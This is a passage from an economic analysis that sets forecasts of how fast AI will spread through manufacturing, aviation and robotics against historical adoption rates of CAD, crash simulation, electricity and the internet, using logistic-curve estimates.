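The August 2028 date matters most for medical devices, whose makers will have to meet the Act's requirements alongside the existing device rules. The EU applies the requirements to aircraft and cars through their own safety laws, so an aircraft maker has to watch EASA's timetable more closely than the dates in the Act.

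Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the postponement leaves most of them in place. For a company that already has its evidence, the later date removes an early cost. A company that does not yet know how to show that its system is reliable has up to 16 more months to find out, and will then face much the same requirements.

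## Forecasts of AI's spread set against the historical rates

If AI spreads through American manufacturing at the speeds that surveys found for CAD, half of manufacturers will be using it between 2031 and 2037. AI has spread faster than that so far, but CAD also started quickly and then slowed. Some forecasters expect AI to transform physical industry within a few years, which would require changes that did not happen with CAD, simulation, electricity or the personal computer.

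### Lags in the earlier cases

| Step | Case | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First use to just over half of plants | CAD in American metalworking | 19 from the first adoption among the 330 plants, 30 from General Motors' first system |
| First full-car run to routine use | Crash simulation at large car makers | About 7 |
| First use to a reorganised design process | Boeing, from the 727 to the 777 | 25 to 34 |
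| First sales to most CAD plants sending designs straight to machines | American metalworking | More than 24 |
| Routine simulation to regulatory acceptance | Aircraft seats | About 10 |
| Routine simulation to regulatory acceptance | Car crashes, for German approval | About 30 |
| Routine simulation to regulatory acceptance | New types of airframe structure | More than 50, and still waiting |

The spread across plants is the best measured of these, because the Census Bureau surveyed thousands of plants twice. Most of the uncertainty is in the starting date, which can change the estimate from 19 years to 30. The dates when regulators accepted simulations are also fairly firm, but the dates when engineers began using them routinely are estimates and could be wrong by several years.

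The data on reorganisation are the weakest. The Boeing evidence covers one company, and nobody counted how many firms redesigned their work around CAD. The share of plants that sent CAD output to machines comes from a good survey, but it is only a proxy, because a plant could reorganise its design office without owning any computer-controlled machines.

The lags overlap, so adding them would overstate the total delay. Boeing was reorganising its design work while many smaller plants were still buying their first CAD system.

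### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what AI can do from when organisations use it and when society changes as a result. Forecasters who give different dates are sometimes predicting different things, but people who use the same definitions and data still disagree.

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, mainly predicts AI's capabilities. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI goes from automating all coding to far exceeding human ability during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, that transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

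The group has since moved its dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

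Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that speed-up by November at under 4%. They then extrapolated several trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and most of the resulting dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. METR would not be surprised by an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so these dates could easily move again.

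Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey with medians of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions, so the 69-year gap reflects how people answer questions about tasks and occupations more than how long firms will take to use the technology. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe the second milestone as needing economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the gap a forecast of how slowly AI will spread.

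None of these forecasts gives a date by which factories will have adopted AI. An AI that could do all white-collar work could design parts, set up simulations and write certification documents. But someone would still have to give it access to the firm's data, decide which of its results to trust and reorganize the work around it.

### Forecasts of how fast AI will spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, the decision to adopt a product, and the wider changes in organisations that follow. Each stage has its own speed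 limit, so faster invention need not speed up the rest. They describe this as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them even by improving itself. Aircraft certification is one such limit. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as a possible cause. He does not expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work. His later wording is easier to defend, since it leaves open whether a sufficiently capable AI could remove the outside limits.

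In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves a quarter of those hours. Prospect reports that software for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which Narayanan and Kapoor also studied, often failed once hospitals used it on real patients.

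Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now treat the obstacles as something people can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announce a research organisation to study those obstacles. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to know whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing, and the equivalent in aviation is certification by analysis.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, assume a faster spread. In their labour-market model, AI efficiency gains reach half their full size after 3.6 years and 95% after 7.1, a path they chose to fit adoption so far. They compared the model with American employment figures up to early 2026. A sudden gain of the same size would have cut hired hours by 4.6%, and no such drop occurred. With the seven-year path, the cut is at most 0.23%, too small to detect in payroll data. The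 figures therefore rule out a sudden gain of that size, but they are consistent with both a seven-year spread and no effect on employment at all.

Manufacturers also forecast a rise of 5 to 6 percentage points in six months, which soon looked too high. In aerospace, Schaefer and colleagues gave dates of 2040 to 2050 for wider certification by analysis, which would be 40 years or more after engineers began using CFD routinely for cruise conditions.

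### Robots and automated factories

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Factories built about 570,000 industrial robot arms, a more mature product, and output of these was doubling every eight years.

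They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant can be converted in six to ten months. The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer were used in humanoids.

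Denain and Rivière conclude that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. They call 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates assume that people run the expansion, without help from superhuman AI or robots that build robots.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks what would happen with that help. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and defines it as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He thinks current systems are not close to this. Such an AI could also operate robots, so machines could build more machines without waiting for workers.

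Binder estimated the speed from American government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The idea is easiest to see in an economy with one product that also serves as its only machine. If R is a year's output per machine after running costs and repairs, and s is the share of that output that owners reinvest, then:

growth rate = s × R, and doubling time = ln(2) / (s × R)

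With R at 0.83, output doubles in ten months if owners reinvest everything and in 20 months if they reinvest half. Binder gives the same 20 months for reinvesting half and roughly a year for the maximum. Allowing for construction time, he still gets well under two years. The first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives around two years at moderate savings rates. In a later part, changes such as using cheaper, shorter-lived equipment cut the doubling time to four to eight months.

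Growth would start more slowly, because the present economy has few robots. Binder expects total output to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years to double. He expects robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years. That level of robot production is well above what Denain and Rivière think likely by 2030, though Binder's forecast starts only once AGI exists.

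In *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview by the research organisation Forethought, Binder's main result is roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. He argues that a place that banned the robots would lose the work to one that allowed them. He also considers a few years of slow adoption minor compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and runs around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. By Kaplinski's 1982 figures, a CAD system would have paid for itself in seven months at an aerospace firm, yet few plants had one a year later. Both calculations leave out training and idle time, among other things.

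### The forecasts as yearly rates

The table gives a logistic slope, k, for the first three forecasts, which are about spread. For robots and total output, which have no ceiling of 100%, it gives the factor by which they grow each year.

| Forecast | What grows | Implied rate | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI's economic effects | k of 0.15 to 0.22, if "decades" means 20 to 30 years from 10% to 90% | CAD in plants, 0.16 to 0.33 |
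| Manufacturers, November 2025 | Share of manufacturers using AI | k of 0.8 to 0.9 | CAD in plants, 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Esposito and Zhang | Efficiency gains from AI | k of about 0.85 | CAD in plants, 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Denain and Rivière | Humanoids built a year, 2027 to 2030 | 2 to 2.5 times a year | Robot arms today, 1.09 times |
| Binder | Output of a fully automated economy | About 2 times a year | CAD sales from 1980 to 1987, about 1.35 times |

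The humanoid forecast starts from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière expect by the end of 2027 and ends at 1.5 to 3 million. Production has grown at that kind of rate in wartime. American production of fighter planes rose 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War, up from 1.25-fold before. Synthetic rubber production rose 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing, but building the industry took four years and enormous government funding.

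The AI Futures Project's dates don't imply a rate of spread, so it would be unfair to assign them one. If they meant that 90% of manufacturers would be using AI by the end of 2027, k would have to be about 2.1, which is six times the faster of CAD's measured rates and 13 times the slower.

### From one manufacturer in seven to half

The time an adoption rate p takes to reach 50%, if everyone eventually adopts, is:

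years = ln((1 − p) / p) / k

At CAD's rates, AI use would take 5.2 or 10.8 years to rise from 15% to 50%. That is the log of the odds ratio, 1.73, divided by CAD's two slopes, 0.334 from the smaller survey and 0.161 from the Census. The latest official figure for manufacturers alone is slightly lower, 13.9% in February 2026, so they would take slightly longer.

AI's spread so far gives a third estimate of k. On the Census Bureau's old question, AI use among manufacturers rose from 1.8% in September 2023 to about 4.7% two years later, which makes k about 0.5. For all American businesses with employees, Esposito and Zhang report a rise from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025 on the old question, and from 17% to 24% between November 2025 and October 2026 on the new one. Both rises also give a k of about 0.5.

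| Starting figure | CAD's faster speed | CAD's slower speed | AI's recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, for illustration | 5.2 years | 10.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 13.9% of manufacturers, any business function, February 2026 | 5.5 years (2031) | 11.3 years (2037) | 3.6 years (2029) |
| 4.7% of manufacturers, producing goods or services, autumn 2025 | 9.0 years (2034) | 18.7 years (2044) | 6.0 years (2031) |
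| 24% of all businesses, any function, October 2026 | 3.5 years (2030) | 7.2 years (2033) | 2.3 years (2029) |

AI has recently spread faster than CAD did at either speed, but it is still early in its curve, when CAD also spread faster. CAD's k was at least 0.31 before 1988 and fell to 0.16 afterwards. If AI use among manufacturers grows with a k of 0.5 until it reaches 39%, CAD's level in 1988, and then slows to 0.16, it would reach 39% in late 2028 and 50% in 2031. The forecast using CAD's faster speed also reaches 50% in 2031.

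The third row of the table is more relevant to factories than the second because it leaves out office uses. Limiting the question to production adds two to seven years to the forecasts.

A lower ceiling also lengthens the wait. The next table starts from 13.9% and keeps CAD's speeds as they are.

| Share of manufacturers that will ever use AI | Years to 50% at CAD's faster speed | Years to 50% at CAD's slower speed |
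|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| 80% | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| 50% or less | Never | Never |

CAD adoption probably had a ceiling too. If that ceiling was 80%, the same surveys imply steeper slopes, 0.37 and 0.21. If AI's ceiling is also 80%, the wait is then 5.6 or 9.7 years, close to the estimates without a ceiling. A low ceiling for AI makes the wait much longer only if CAD's ceiling was higher. Chatbots seem unlikely to have a lower ceiling than CAD, since every manufacturer writes emails, but systems that suit mass production, such as machine vision, quite possibly do.

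### Reasons to expect a faster spread than CAD's

Firms can start using AI without buying anything like a CAD workstation. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, point out that AI runs on equipment firms already own and that people use it by typing or speaking. Nearly half of manufacturing workers use generative AI at work, so many firms will be formally adopting technology their employees already use.

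Price may matter less from now on. Anthropic's business customers used its models most for tasks that cost relatively more, and Appel and colleagues take this as evidence that capability matters more to those customers than cost. But the finding, like INPUT's similar one about CAD, leaves out firms that had not bought the product, and Anthropic sells the models it was studying.

AI could also do some of the work that slowed the spread of CAD. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that skilled workers used to figure out how to apply a new technology, and that AI might now do this instead. An AI that could install software, convert old files and train staff would reduce the costs that weighed most on small plants considering CAD.

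The early figures are consistent with this. In 1988, the ratio of CAD users to non-users was about 12 times higher among the largest metalworking plants than among the smallest. The same ratio for AI is about three times higher among large manufacturers than among small ones. The comparison is rough because the size classes differ. The AI gap could also widen when firms move from chatbots to systems that need the firms' own data.

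AI could set up simulations and also compare their results with old tests. A team that can check a model against fifty past tests instead of five would know more about the model's errors and might satisfy a regulator sooner.

AI could also spread through new firms, which have no old working practices to give up. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms lost less from AI or even gained. Esposito and Zhang show that firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later, as computers were spreading, accounted for 42% of American payroll employment by 1998. That large shift took 20 years, though, and the figure covers the whole economy, where starting a business is usually easier than in aircraft or car manufacturing. Studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find that start-ups have risen by 10% to 20% in industries where AI helps most with founding a firm. By early 2026, however, employment at newly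 opened workplaces had not risen faster in industries more exposed to AI.

### Reasons to expect a similar or slower spread

Tests, construction and approvals take time that does not shrink when design gets faster. If these steps take up a share s of a project's total duration, speeding up the other steps can make the whole project at most 1/s times as fast. The table uses airliners to give a rough estimate of s. The estimate includes only the time between first flight and entry into service, and assumes that AI cuts the time before first flight to zero.

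| Aircraft | Years from launch to service | Years from first flight to service | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 times |
| 787 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 times |
| 777X | 13 or more | 7 or more | Less than 2 times |

The real limits are lower because Boeing also had to build the aircraft and break test airframes. They would rise if regulators accepted analysis in place of half the flight test conditions, as Gregg thought possible.

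Binder argues that even if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because workers on the other 19 can move to that one. This argument applies to labour but not to steps that must happen in sequence. Extra engineers cannot cut a year of flight testing to a month, though extra test aircraft can shorten it somewhat.

Engineers also have more trouble bounding AI's errors than those of a finite element program. They can rerun the program with smaller elements to check that the result settles, but a neural network has no equivalent step. It may be accurate on thousands of familiar cases and badly wrong on one that looks similar. Regulators took about ten years to accept seat simulations, although the physics of a seat crash was well understood. They are likely to need at least as long to accept neural networks in critical roles, unless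 someone finds a good way to measure the networks' reliability.

Data is a more ordinary obstacle. Appel and colleagues conclude that AI needs the right background information to handle complex work, and that some firms may first have to modernise their data at high cost. AI can help convert old records, but a person has to notice when an archived drawing is out of date.

### Electricity, computers and the choice of CAD

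CAD is only one technology, and a poorly chosen comparison could mislead in either direction. The table gives logistic slopes for three other technologies and for generative AI, all with a ceiling of 100%. The survey figures come from Esposito and Zhang, who also report that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power in about 1904. Electricity's share reached about half around 1920, according to the economic historian Paul David.

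| Technology | Measure | k | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Share of factory power, 10% in 1904 to about half in 1920 | 0.14 | 32 years |
| Computers | Share of workers using one at work, 25% in 1984 to 46% in 1993 | 0.10 | 42 years |
| CAD | Share of metalworking plants, two surveys | 0.16 and 0.33 | 27 and 13 years |
| Internet | Share of workers using it at work, 16% in 1997 to 42% in 2003 | 0.22 | 20 years |
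| Generative AI | Share of workers using it for their job, 33% in 2024 to 45% in 2026 | 0.25 | 17 years |

CAD spread fairly quickly compared with the other technologies here, so it was not chosen to make AI look slow. Generative AI is spreading among workers at a rate between CAD's two speeds, and only slightly faster than the internet did. The internet figure is uncertain because most of the rise came in a single year, from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001.

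Claims that AI has spread at unprecedented speed depend on the starting date. Appel and colleagues say that AI took two years to reach adoption rates that took the internet five. Esposito and Zhang count from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and find that workplace use of AI is about level with that of the internet at the same age. Counting from ChatGPT would make AI nearly four years younger. It is hard to say which starting date is fairer, though few people outside research had any use for GPT-2.

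The comparison is probably biased towards a fast spread, because economists measure technologies that succeeded and leave out most of those that firms tried and dropped. Even industrial robots, which succeeded, are still absent from most American plants. If the physical uses of AI spread like robots and the office uses like the internet, an average of the two rates would not describe either accurately.

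### Forecasts that need a break from the record

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to spread fits the historical record. So do a date of 2040 or later for wider certification by analysis and a forecast that half of American manufacturers will be using AI for something by the early 2030s. Esposito and Zhang assume that AI will spread in seven years, which is faster than any technology in the table spread and faster than AI's own recent pace among businesses. Their assumption is more believable for office work than for production.

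Binder's annual doubling would require a clear break from the historical rates. Machines would have to install, maintain and repair equipment as well as run production, because otherwise a factory would still have to find and train people. New owners would also have to be able to build such factories from scratch. Output would then no longer depend on thousands of existing plants changing how they work, which was the slowest step with CAD. Companies have built highly automated factories before, but people still designed, equipped and maintained them.

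The wartime cases are the nearest precedent for such a break. Governments could order car plants to make tanks and would pay almost any price, but production fell as soon as the orders stopped. A private boom in robots would instead need buyers who expected to profit from them for years, which depends on how well the robots work in places not designed for them.

For AI to spread through regulated products faster than the historical rates, either it would also have to produce evidence whose errors regulators could bound, or governments would have to accept less evidence than they do now. AI could come to produce such evidence gradually, one function at a time, as happened with seats. Governments could relax their requirements quickly in a war or under intense competition between countries, which is the pressure Binder expects. One serious accident could reverse that, since the FAA became stricter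 with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 concerns what AI can do, so it could be right without any of this happening. If it is right, firms would soon have access to far more engineering skill than they could ever have hired, which would remove the shortage of trained people that held back CAD in small plants. But aircraft makers would still need flight tests and final approval, and factories would still need machines that take months or years to build.
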